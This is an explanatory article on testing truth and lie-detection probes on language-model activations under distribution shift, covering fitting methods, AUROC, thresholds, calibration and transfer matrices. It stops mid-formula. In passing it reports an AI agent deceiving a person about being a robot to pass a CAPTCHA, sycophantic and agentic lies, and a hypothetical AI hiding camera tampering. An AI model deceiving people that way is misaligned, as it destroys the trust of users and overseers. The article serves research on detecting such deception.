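# How truth probes and latent knowledge methods are tested under distribution shift

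## What is being tested, and why ordinary test sets do not settle it

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores whether a statement is true, or whether the model's answer is a lie. Researchers build these probes because a model's output does not reliably reflect the information inside it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent based on GPT-4 got a person's help with a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human, while its private scratchpad contained the plan to hide that it was a robot. A model's output can also differ from its internal information without any deceit. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements at or near the maximum in every model studied, although several base models (models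 that have been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants) did not use that information in their answers.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and that Azaria and Mitchell applied them to the truthfulness of language models in 2023. Developers have to fit a truth probe on examples whose answers they know, but they want to use it on examples whose answers they don't know. The tests below are all meant to check whether a probe still works after that shift.

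### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using only that position and earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are called activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) closely studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

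Information flows only forward through a sentence, so the vector over "The" in "The earth is round" contains nothing about roundness, while the vector over "round" can draw on the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, therefore used vectors from the end of the statement. They chose late layers because they guessed that a model works out grammar and word meaning before anything like truth. Marks and Tegmark tested which positions matter. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied activations one at a time from the true run into the false one and measured how much each copy shifted the model towards answering "TRUE". Activations over the statement's last word and its full stop had a clear effect, so Marks and Tegmark took their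 vectors from there.

To fit a probe, researchers run a few hundred sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, through the language model. They keep one vector per sentence, always from the same layer and token position. The probe is fitted to these vectors and their true or false labels, without the text. Each vector is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and fitting finds one direction along which the true points tend to lie further out than the false ones, and one threshold on that direction. A new sentence is classified as true if its vector extends past the threshold along that direction. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

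*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to offer one explanation of why a system trained to predict the next token might contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements in the training text, and false ones alongside false ones, then separating the two helps the model predict what comes next.

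### Three ways to find the direction

Logistic regression is the usual method for training the probe. The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w is the direction, b is an offset that sets the threshold, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.

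Difference in means needs no optimiser. Its direction is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark prefer it because of a weakness they describe in logistic regression. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel out the unrelated property, because this separates the training points better, and the result no longer points along truth. Difference in means does not make this adjustment. Marks and Tegmark do add a similar correction, multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, when the test examples come from the training dataset, but they drop it for every other dataset. So even at the fitting stage, the direction that best separates one dataset can differ from the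 best one to use on another.

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, uses no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-no questions and turn each into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They take an activation vector from each half. From all the "Yes" vectors they subtract the "Yes" average, and from all the "No" vectors the "No" average, so that the final word does not give the two groups away. Then they fit a probe that minimises the sum of two penalties:

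- consistency: [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]², which is zero when the two scores add up to one;
- confidence: the square of the smaller of the two scores, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a consistency penalty of zero and a confidence penalty of 0.16. At 0.99 and 0.01, the total penalty falls to 0.0001, so training pushes the scores to the extremes however certain the model is. The penalties also do not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

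Neither penalty depends on whether an answer is true, so a probe can satisfy both by tracking something else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions yields a probe with the best possible loss. The probe scores the "Yes" half 1 when the property holds and 0 when it does not, and scores the "No" half the opposite way. They then appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Levinstein and Herrmann found the same fault without adding a distracting word, when they used plain statements and their negations as contrast pairs. Their probes reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer the average score was 0.968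 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe was detecting the word "not", even though subtracting the averages should have hidden it.

### Labels run out where the probe is wanted

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to illustrate a difficulty that makes going without labels attractive. An AI system operates the building's machinery to protect a diamond. For each plan, a predictor inside the system forecasts what the camera will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video looks just as good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, and eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out.

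The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters fit such data. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the scene into an answer. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video. The two give identical answers, and so have the same loss, on every scene that people understand. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. More simple labelled scenes would therefore not distinguish them, whether used for training or testing.

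Levinstein and Herrmann raise the same worry about truth probes, which are about the simplest kind of reporter. A dataset can include only statements with a clear label, such as the atomic number of scandium, which rules out "France is hexagonal" or a claim about the minimum wage and unemployment. Among the statements that remain, truth coincides almost completely with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. A probe for any of those properties would also score very well. Levinstein and Herrmann think careful selection can separate truth from some of these properties, but not from all of them without giving up reliable labels.

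*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) restates the problem as two requirements that experiments can test. A probe fitted on questions that are easy for people should still work on hard ones, and a probe fitted where the model's output is truthful should still work where it is not. The paper also notes that nobody can score a method on questions that defeat the experts, since there would be no answers to score it against. Every test therefore substitutes questions whose answers the experimenters have but withhold from the probe.

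### Two kinds of shift

Researchers fit a probe on source data, then test or use it on target data. If both come from one dataset, with test examples set aside at random before fitting, the result is an in-distribution score. Burns and colleagues fitted on 60% of each dataset and tested on the other 40%, while Marks and Tegmark used an 80/20 split. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between source and target, and it takes two forms that cause different problems.

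In one form of distribution shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fits a truth probe on bare statements and then applies it to text inside a chat template, the markers that frame the turns of a conversation. "Paris is in France" is true in either format, but its activations may differ. The probe still worked on the templated text, with an AUROC (the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one) of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B.

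In the other form, the relation itself changes. Each sentence keeps its truth value, but truth correlates differently with some other feature that the activations also carry. Marks and Tegmark measured one such feature, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement as text. It correlates with truth at 0.85 across their city statements but at −0.63 across the negations of those statements, because the model still rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had learned to detect probable text would look like a good truth probe on the first set but would tend to score false statements above true ones on the second.

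### What a random split leaves open

The city statements also show why the in-distribution score gives no warning of this. Compare truth with a simpler property, whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | True? | Do city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
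| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |

A dataset of affirmative statements contains only rows like the first two, where the columns agree. A random split puts such rows in both the training and test sets, so a probe for "belongs together" gets a perfect test score, as would a probe for truth. A larger test set would measure the score more precisely but still would not distinguish the two probes.

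Poulis and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted a probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities, and from layer 4 onwards the in-distribution score was nearly perfect. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked practically every false statement above every true one, while probes from the middle layers did well. Scores on the random split therefore gave no reason to choose a middle layer over layer 6.

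The feature that misleads a probe is usually subtler than a telltale word left in by careless dataset design. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording, without activations or world knowledge, stays close to chance on most truth datasets under a random split. A probe may instead respond to whether Paris and France belong together, using knowledge that the model supplies.

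### What testers hold out

Since the random split cannot separate such features, testers choose a property on which the target will differ from the source by design, the held-out axis. The main ones in use are these:

- Topic: Azaria and Mitchell fitted probes on five subjects, such as animals and companies, and tested them on a sixth.
- Wording and negation: *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fits on affirmative statements and tests on their negations, so that the knowledge involved is the same and only the syntax differs.
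- Language: the source states its facts in English, say, and the target states the same facts in another language.
- Difficulty: Poulis and colleagues increase the number of steps needed to check a statement, from one fact about one city to a count over six cities and two countries.
- Task: they also move from recalled facts to arithmetic, with statements such as "37 + 15 = 52".
- Persona or pressure: the prompt gives the model a character to play or a reason to please the user, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes with in-distribution scores above 0.95 missed sycophantic lies.
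- Kind of lie: Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compares lies that a prompt induces with lies that training has built into the model, while *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each probe on types of lie absent from its training data.
- Author of the text: many datasets consist of sentences that people wrote, whereas a lie detector in use has to judge the model's own replies, the kind of text on which Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained theirs.
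- Length of context: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

A target can differ from its source in several of these ways at once. In the test Mallen and colleagues consider central, the probe is trained on easy questions in prompts where the model answers correctly, then tested on hard questions in prompts where the model has learned to answer wrongly.

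## What the scores measure, and what they hide

After choosing a target, testers summarize the probe's performance on it with a metric. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same probe depending on the metric, and AUROC, a common choice, does not detect one frequent kind of failure.

### AUROC depends only on the order of the scores

Raising a probe's threshold lets fewer false statements pass as true but also rejects more true ones. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold. AUROC, the area under the curve, equals the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting as half. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in four of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

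Adding 2 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, as does any other transformation that preserves the order. Within one dataset this is convenient, because nobody has to pick a threshold. Under a distribution shift it can be misleading. Suppose that a probe's scores for true and for false statements each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that all scores are 2 higher on the target:

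| | Mean score, true | Mean score, false | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | +1 | −1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Target | +3 | +1 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The means are 2 apart in both rows, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two such scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements that the threshold accepts and the share of false statements that it rejects. On the source, both shares are 84%. On the target, the same threshold accepts nearly all the true statements but also 84% of the false ones.

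Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, criticise machine-learning researchers for judging generalisation by AUROC. They point out that anyone who uses a classifier on new data has to fix the threshold beforehand, so matching AUROCs on two datasets do not show that the classifier will work. They propose that researchers also report "drift" scores. One compares the datasets at each threshold on the two shares that are averaged in balanced accuracy, then sums the squared differences. Another measures the distance between groups of scores. In the example above, the distance between the source's true statements and the target's false ones would be zero, since both centre on +1.

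AUROC can be interpreted in terms of decisions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that it equals accuracy averaged over a range of class balances, from mostly true statements to mostly false ones. But each probe's own scores determine that range, so two probes' accuracies may be averaged over different ranges. The average also doesn't account for whether a missed lie is worse than a false alarm.

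### Thresholds transfer worse than directions

The uniform shift in the example is invented, but researchers have measured similar effects in several kinds of detector. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) studied activation probes that detect compliance, fitting a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains and applying them to every other domain. Average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but false-positive rates rose. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of the negatives in its own domain. In other domains, the median false-positive rate was 7%, and at the 95th percentile of the transfers it was 26% to 31%.

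A change of writing style can have the same effect on truth probes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, rewrote 500 medical exam questions in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, each with a right and a wrong answer. Probes fitted on the textbook style lost about 0.10 AUROC on average in the other three. But for one language model, the best cutoff on the probe's 0-to-1 scale ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best cutoff for classifiers that detect malicious prompts also varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.73, when whole datasets were held out.

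To measure this loss, testers have to set the threshold without the target's labels. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) does so for metrics that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. In one of its set-ups, the threshold for summaries comes from dialogue and paraphrase data. Picking the threshold that works best on the target inflates the score. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found that this added an average of 0.083 to balanced accuracy in pneumonia detection from medical images, and called the result an "invalid oracle".

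A misplaced threshold can often be corrected with little or no labelled target data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. In seven test settings where positive cases were rarer than in training, the transferred threshold gave accuracy 0.23 lower than the best possible threshold. Refitting only the threshold on eight labelled target videos closed 92.7% of that gap. The pneumonia study closed a similar share of its gap with no target labels, using only the proportion of positives in the target data.

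Both repairs are harder to apply to lie detection. In those video settings, 13% to 29% of cases were positive. If only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a random sample of eight will contain no lies 99% of the time. The developer also probably doesn't know the proportion of lies.

### Pooled and paired comparisons

Some testers merge several datasets and compute one AUROC over all of them. In the worked example, with equal numbers of source and target statements, the result is about 0.84. In half of the true-false pairs, both statements come from the same dataset, and 92% of those pairs are in the right order. In the other half, which pair statements from different datasets, a true target statement almost always outscores a false source statement, but a true source statement outscores a false target statement only half the time.

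Pooled AUROC therefore reflects shifts between datasets, which suits a monitor that applies one threshold to all inputs. But it also depends on the mix of datasets. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks perfectly within every group but orders the groups by an irrelevant label. With four groups of equal size, its pooled AUROC is only 0.625.

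Movahhedrad and colleagues then compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks but the lower pooled AUROC under some mix of the tasks. The researchers searched for such mixes and do not claim that the mixes are realistic. All 66 reversals disappeared when they mapped each method's scores to ranks within each task, so differences in scale between tasks had caused the reversals.

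Many truth datasets pair a true and a false version of each statement, which allows a more lenient score: how often the true version scores higher than the false one. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes on matched harmful and harmless requests, warns that this score can be high even when no single threshold works across pairs. For example, if the true statement in each of ten pairs scores slightly higher than its partner, but scores differ widely from pair to pair, the pair score is 100% while the AUROC over all statements can be just 0.55. A user who sees one answer at a time cannot make the paired comparison.

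### When the ranking is reversed

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. At 0.05, it ranks 95% of true-false pairs in the wrong order, and multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.95. The activations contain the relevant information, but the probe's scores have the wrong sign. In an extreme case, the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested on negated statements had an AUROC of about 0.

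If testers flipped the sign after looking at the target's labels, they would report that failure as a near-perfect result. A user without labels would have no reason to flip it and would get the reversed verdicts. Flipping also inflates the scores of probes that have learned nothing. If their AUROCs scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, always reporting the better of the two signs raises the average to 0.54. Partly for this reason, Movahhedrad and colleagues fix the orientation of every score before evaluation.

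The sign of an unsupervised probe such as CCS is arbitrary. If testers choose it by accuracy, as Burns and colleagues did, and choose it again on each target, they cannot detect a reversal. They can avoid this by fixing the sign with a few labelled source examples and keeping it for every target. The method then needs labels, but only enough to make one binary choice.

Choosing the layer on target labels has a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels before fitting, so that the probes had nothing to learn. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one condition. Their main results also use the best layer for each style. Under other selection rules, the average drop between styles ranges from 0.08 to 0.16.

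### False alarms when lies are rare

A lie detector will probably be used on far more honest answers than lies, and its users can check only a limited number of flagged answers. Many testers therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of honest answers, and report the share of lies it flags.

Recall at 1% false positives can be low even when AUROC is high. In the worked example, a threshold of −1.33 rejects the lowest-scoring 1% of true statements on the source and catches 37% of the false ones. If the tester keeps that threshold on the target, recall falls to 1% because the false statements now score higher. If the tester resets it using the target's own true statements, recall returns to 37%. Recall at 1% false positives on a shifted dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the threshold was set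 on the source or the target.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, fitted probes to detect misleading reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

AUROC and recall at 1% false positives can move in opposite directions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compared balanced training sets with unbalanced sets of a few positive examples and many negative ones. For probes trained on spam emails with one to ten positive examples and tested on spam text messages, the unbalanced sets raised AUROC by 0.012 on average but lowered recall at 1% false positives by 0.031.

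Flagging 1% can mean flagging 1% of tokens or 1% of whole answers. When Cooney tried to reproduce a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, he could match the published performance only by setting the threshold as their code did, at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, though the paper described flagging 1% of whole answers.

When lies are rare, most of the answers a probe flags can be honest, even if its recall is high and its false-positive rate is low. Recall is calculated only from lies and the false-positive rate only from honest answers, so neither reflects how rare lies are. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, the probe flags 95 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%. On a balanced test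 set, the same probe would have a precision of 99%.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows the effect in data on hallucinations (claims that a source document does not support). Its probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 and worked well at the default threshold when 34.9% of the texts contained hallucinations. For two text generators with a hallucination rate near 10%, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to about 0.40. Some of that drop would occur even if the probe ranked texts equally well for every generator, because F1 falls as positive cases become rarer.

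Measuring low false-positive rates also requires large test sets. With 100 honest answers, a 1% rate is one false alarm. Even a probe with no false alarms on 300 honest answers could have a true rate of about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Scores relative to a ceiling

An accuracy of 0.75 may be poor on an easy dataset and excellent on one where the model encodes little information about the answers. To account for this, some testers divide the transferred probe's accuracy by the accuracy of a probe trained on the target dataset, and call the ratio recovered accuracy. If the target-trained probe scores 0.90, a transferred probe that scores 0.75 has a recovered accuracy of 83%.

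That figure is inflated because it counts accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. On a balanced yes-or-no dataset, random guessing is 50% accurate, so it would "recover" 56% by the same measure. Measured from chance, the transferred probe achieves (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 62.5%, of the possible gain.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, define two related scores for reward models, which here judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. S is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the accuracy of the best available method when it may train on target data. Z is the accuracy of a simple rule that involves no training at all, choosing whichever response the language model finds more probable as text. With S = 0.70, Z = 0.55 and T = 0.90:

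- Elicitation is S/T = 0.78. Clymer and colleagues interpret it as the share of examples a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right.
- Differential Elicitation is (S − Z)/T = 0.17. It counts only the improvement over the untrained rule.

The maximum Differential Elicitation score is below 1. Even a method that matched the ceiling would score (0.90 − 0.55)/0.90 = 0.39, so 0.17 is a little under half of what was achievable. The maximum also differs between datasets, which complicates averaging.

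All these ratios depend on T measuring what the model can do without help from peculiarities of the target data. Clymer and colleagues point out that this fails if training on the target data teaches the model new facts or skills, or cues that exist only in that data. In their datasets on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the correct answer coincides perfectly with particular prompts, so a model trained on them can score well by learning the prompts alone. If this raises T from 0.80 to 1.00, the Elicitation of a source-trained model with S = 0.70 drops from 0.875 to 0.70, although its answers are the same.

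To limit the problem, Clymer and colleagues made cleaned versions of some target datasets, without the telltale prompts, and measured T on those. They also used at most 650 examples for this training, so that it would draw out existing abilities more than add new ones. T is provisional, because a better training method would raise it and lower every earlier Elicitation score.

### Partly correct answers and probabilities

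AUROC requires each answer to be either right or wrong, but a long summary may be mostly accurate. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, test probes that estimate how reliable a model's output is, and score them with the Prediction-Rejection Ratio, or PRR. The tester discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and plots the average correctness of the rest. A good probe removes the worst answers first, so the curve rises quickly. PRR compares the area under this curve with two references:

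PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

The random reference discards answers in random order, and the oracle discards them from worst to best. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches the random reference, and a negative value is worse than random.

If the probe discards four answers in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, the average correctness of the remaining answers is 0.50 at the start, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, which averages 0.67. The oracle's curve averages 0.79 and the random one 0.50, so PRR is 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75. PRR can be calculated with partial marks for correctness, but it too depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so it would be identical on the source and target of the worked example.

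Calibration error does change in that example. It measures whether a probe's scores work as probabilities. If the probe gives ten statements a score of 0.9 and only seven are true, the gap is 0.2. To compute expected calibration error, testers sort the scores into bins, often ten, take the gap between the average score and the actual share of true statements in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Clymer and colleagues use a root-mean-square version with five bins, all of equal weight:

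RMS calibration error = √[(1/5) Σ (average score in bin − share correct in bin)²]

In the worked example, p = σ(2s) turns a score s into a perfectly calibrated probability on the source, assuming equal numbers of true and false statements. On the target, an average false statement has s = 1, so it gets an 88% probability of being true.

By convention, an expected calibration error below 0.05 counts as well calibrated. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found an error of 0.023 within domains and 0.156 across them. Miscalibration can also occur without a shift. Mishra and colleagues found an average error of 0.341 across four models and four styles, and no combination was below 0.19, even when the training and test styles matched. Platt scaling, which uses some labelled examples to fit a logistic curve from raw scores to probabilities, reduced the average to 0.135.

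A detector can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the detector with the second-highest AUROC had a calibration error of 0.372. It gave most answers a hallucination probability between 0.05 and 0.20, but between 39% and 69% of those answers contained hallucinations. The best-calibrated detector, with an error of 0.083, ranked fourth of six by AUROC.

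### How much the results vary

Every score also depends on chance, in part through the random seed, which can affect the probe's starting weights and the order of its training data. Stacey and colleagues trained the same probe with five seeds and tested it on a set of science questions. The standard deviation of PRR was 0.03 when the training data came from the same dataset and 0.10 when it came from a different task. For another probe, on the model's last layer, one seed gave −0.33 on the different-task test, which looks like a reversed ranking, but the five-seed average was −0.02, or chance. Averaging scores over three datasets halved the first probe's different-task deviation to 0.05. The noise is largest under the big shifts that robustness tests are meant to measure, so a result from one seed on one dataset far from the training data is weak evidence.

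The choice of test examples also affects the score. Mishra and colleagues estimate this effect by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the test set and recomputing AUROC on each. They always draw the right and wrong versions of a fact together, because treating them as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

More examples from a dataset improve the estimate for that dataset, but estimating performance on a new dataset requires more datasets. Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.55 on five targets, each with so many examples that sampling error is negligible. The mean is 0.84, but treating the five as a random sample of possible targets gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.64 to the maximum of 1. Real targets are rarely a random sample, so even this interval may be too narrow. Testing every pair of datasets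 adds less information than the same number of independent tests would, because the pairs reuse the same datasets. For example, the 380 transfers in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* all come from the same 20 domains.

An average can also hide the failures that matter most. AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.05 on two targets average 0.50, the same as chance on both, but the probe separates the classes well on the first target and ranks them in reverse on the second. In the compliance study, average accuracy at a threshold halfway between the classes fell only from 0.903 to 0.880 across domains, but accuracy in the worst cases was 0.556, close to guessing. The worst result is more informative than the average for someone who cannot predict which kind of target the probe will be used on. But it is noisier, and it tends to fall as testers add targets, so two probes' worst results are comparable only on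 the same set of targets.

### Which question each score answers

| Score | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on one dataset | Do true statements tend to score above false ones? | Whether any threshold chosen beforehand works |
| AUROC over pooled datasets | Does one ranking hold across all the datasets together? | What happens under a different mix of datasets |
| Share of pairs in the right order | Does a true statement outscore its own false version? | Whether single statements can be judged alone |
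| Balanced accuracy at the source threshold | Do the verdicts still hold without adjustment? | Whether moving the threshold would repair them |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | How many lies does the probe catch for a given rate of false alarms? | How many flags are correct, unless the lie rate is known |
| Precision at a stated lie rate | What share of the flags are correct? | How many lies the probe misses |
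| Recovered accuracy, Elicitation | How close does the probe or model come to one trained on the target? | How much of the score is guesswork, and whether the ceiling relies on target-only cues |
| Differential Elicitation | How much does source training add to an untrained rule? | How large an improvement was possible |
| Prediction-Rejection Ratio | Does discarding the lowest-rated answers leave better ones? | Where to stop discarding |
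| Calibration error | Do the scores match actual frequencies? | Whether the probe separates true from false |

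## Training on one dataset and testing on another

A single score may depend on a lucky or unlucky choice of source and target datasets. Researchers who have several labelled datasets can test every pairing of source and target and put the scores in a table, called a transfer matrix. Some have used these matrices to argue that language models have one general truth direction, and others to argue that they have many unrelated ones.

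### Building and reading a matrix

Testers first fix the language model, the layer, the token position and the fitting method. They split each dataset into training and test examples, fit one probe per dataset, and run every probe on the test examples of every dataset. Four datasets give four probes and 16 scores. In this invented example, rows are sources, columns are targets, and the scores are AUROCs:

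| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D | Mean of other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Mean of other sources | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the in-distribution scores, which average 0.98. The 12 off-diagonal cells hold the transfer scores, which average 0.66, the figure papers usually quote. The row means show which datasets are good to train on. A probe fitted on B works fairly well on the other datasets, while one fitted on D does not. The column means show which datasets are hard to transfer to, and D is the hardest. But a probe trained and tested on D scores 0.96, so the activations do contain the information needed.

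Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. The probe fitted on A scores 0.85 on C, but the probe fitted on C scores 0.70 on A. This can happen when one dataset is more varied. For example, a probe fitted on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements about cities also works on affirmative statements alone, while a probe fitted only on affirmative statements may fail on the mixture.

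The score of 0.21 from D to C means that the ranking is reversed, though nothing in the overall mean of 0.66 shows it.

When reporting transfer results, Burns and colleagues put training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns, while Marks and Tegmark do the opposite. A reader who assumes the wrong layout will mistake good training datasets for easy test datasets.

### Cells that share a dataset

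All the cells in a row use the same probe, so a misleading feature in its training data lowers scores across the row. Mislabelled or unusual test examples affect every score in a column, because those cells share a test set. In the invented matrix, D is the training or test set in six of the 12 transfers, and removing it raises the off-diagonal mean from 0.66 to 0.83.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each transfer score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the source, an effect of the target and some noise specific to the pair. If these effects are independent, the variance of the off-diagonal mean for n datasets is

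σ²_source/n + σ²_target/n + σ²_pair/[n(n − 1)]

Only the last term shrinks with the number of cells. With 20 datasets and a standard deviation of 0.10 for each effect, the standard error of the mean is 0.032. Treating the 380 transfers as independent would give 0.009, less than a third of that. Testers can get a more realistic error estimate by resampling whole datasets, with all their cells, instead of individual cells. Repeating the matrix on more language models doesn't solve the problem, since every model is run on the same datasets.

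### The first matrices

Burns and colleagues trained and tested CCS, their unsupervised method, on every pair of ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic, completing stories and answering yes-no questions, and the answer words varied from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". On most datasets, probes trained on other datasets were nearly as accurate as a probe trained on that dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, 0.6 points more than CCS without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that probes trained on easy tasks transfer well because right and wrong answers differ more clearly in the activations. They take these results as evidence that models may represent truth in a way that does not depend on the task.

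Their design makes transfer look easier than it would be in practice. They normalised the activations of each dataset separately, which removes any overall shift between source and target but requires a batch of target examples. They also chose the sign by accuracy on each test set, which hid any reversed rankings. The scores without transfer were modest, so there was less accuracy to lose.

Marks and Tegmark used simpler material: templated statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, plus more varied statements from earlier work. They trained probes on a few of these datasets in three sizes of LLaMA-2 and tested them on the others. Transfer improved with model size. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified the statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy,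 regardless of the fitting method. Probes also transferred better when the training data included both statements and their opposites.

Marks and Tegmark's explanation of this second result also accounts for reversed cells. Suppose that a model represents truth, t, along one direction with strength a, and close association, c, along a direction at right angles to it with strength b. Both t and c are +1 or −1. In affirmative statements about cities, c equals t. A difference-in-means probe fitted there picks up both directions, and its score for a new statement is proportional to

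a²t + b²c

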